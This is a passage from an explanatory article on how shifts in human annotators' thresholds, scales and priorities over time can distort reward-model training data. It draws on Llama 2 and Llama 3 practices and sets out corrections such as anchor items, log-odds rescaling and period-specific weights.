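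A rise in the share of pairs labeled negligibly different could plausibly come from better models, but changed raters could produce the same trend. Suppose an annotator calls a difference negligible when the perceived gap in quality is below 0.5, and an early pair has a gap of 0.6. Better models might narrow the gap to 0.4. If the responses stayed the same but the annotator came to perceive every gap as a fifth smaller, the gap would be 0.48. Or the annotator might still perceive a gap of 0.6 but now call any gap below 0.7 negligible. In all three cases, the annotator would label the difference negligible.

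As the models changed, new annotators joined, the existing ones became more familiar with the task, and Meta asked annotators to write progressively harder prompts. The batch ratings alone aren't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

Meta could have run a better test, since it set aside 1,000 examples from each batch to evaluate its reward models. Annotators in the final week could have re-rated some of the first week's pairs blind, which would have shown whether they used the categories differently by then.

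The distinction affects training even if everyone still picks the same winner. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m inside the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest category. A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart, so annotators who become reluctant to say "significantly better" train the reward model to produce smaller score differences. Like a "both are bad" vote, the strength rating reintroduces an absolute judgment into the comparison.

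*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a filter that kept only pairs in which annotators rated the winner "better" or "significantly better" than the other response. If later annotators reserved those ratings for larger differences in quality, the filter would discard more of the recent labels, and older labels would make up a larger share of the training data.

A reward model's overall accuracy can also fall because more of the comparisons are close calls, even if the model is no worse at judging them. Llama 2's helpfulness model predicted 80.7% of the "significantly better" choices on helpfulness and 54.7% of those where the difference was negligible. At those rates, it would score 68% on a batch split equally between the two kinds and 60% on a batch in which four-fifths were negligible. Developers should compare accuracy within each category before concluding that preferences have moved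 away from the reward model.

### Matching the correction to the shift

Which correction to use depends on which part of the rating changed. The table includes falling accuracy, which isn't a response shift but can look like one.

| Change in the rater | Effect of pooling the labels | Suitable correction | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: higher or lower threshold | Answers from different dates end up in the wrong order | Period effects from anchor items | The threshold moved equally for all answers |
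| Recalibration: stretched or compressed scale | The model learns preferences of the wrong strength | Rescaling with anchor comparisons | Noise stayed the same |
| Reprioritization | Opposing preferences cancel | Separate weights for each period, or discounting | The developer has chosen which priorities to follow |
| Reconceptualization | One label covers two different categories | Relabelling under one definition | The developer has chosen a definition |
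| Falling accuracy | Labels become noisier, or mistakes lean one way | Tracking each rater against known answers | Known answers exist |

If raters' thresholds moved by different amounts, the developer needs a separate term for each rater as well as each month. Side-by-side comparisons avoid the problem unless the developer also trains on strength ratings or "both are bad" votes.

Rescaling uses the ratio of log-odds. Suppose annotators preferred the better answer in two anchor pairs 73% and 88% of the time in January, and 69% and 83% in December. The log-odds fell from 1.0 to 0.8 for the first pair and from 2.0 to 1.6 for the second. Both ratios are 0.8, so dividing the December log-odds by 0.8 restores January's scale. But careless clicking could produce almost the same figures. Checks with known answers can help tell whether the annotators are seeing smaller differences or paying less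 attention.

To handle reprioritization, a developer can let the reward model's weights vary by period, as the Duke researchers did when they looked for changed priorities between their two rounds. Early labels still help to estimate the weights that stayed the same. The developer then trains the policy with the weights from the period it has decided to follow. This method requires anchor pairs that set one feature against another, such as an accurate answer against a warm one, because raters' choices reveal little about their priorities when one answer is better at everything. When the features are hard to name, discounting the early labels is a practical substitute, but only if the developer has reason to trust the later judgments.

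Reweighting or discounting old labels can't add information that the labels never contained. If January's annotators ignored sources, their choices can't show how much December's annotators would value a source in the same answers. Someone has to judge those answers again. A developer can save work by starting with answers whose labels would differ under the two definitions, such as those that cite sources and those that make factual claims without citing any. It can keep the old labels wherever a random check finds that they match the new definition.
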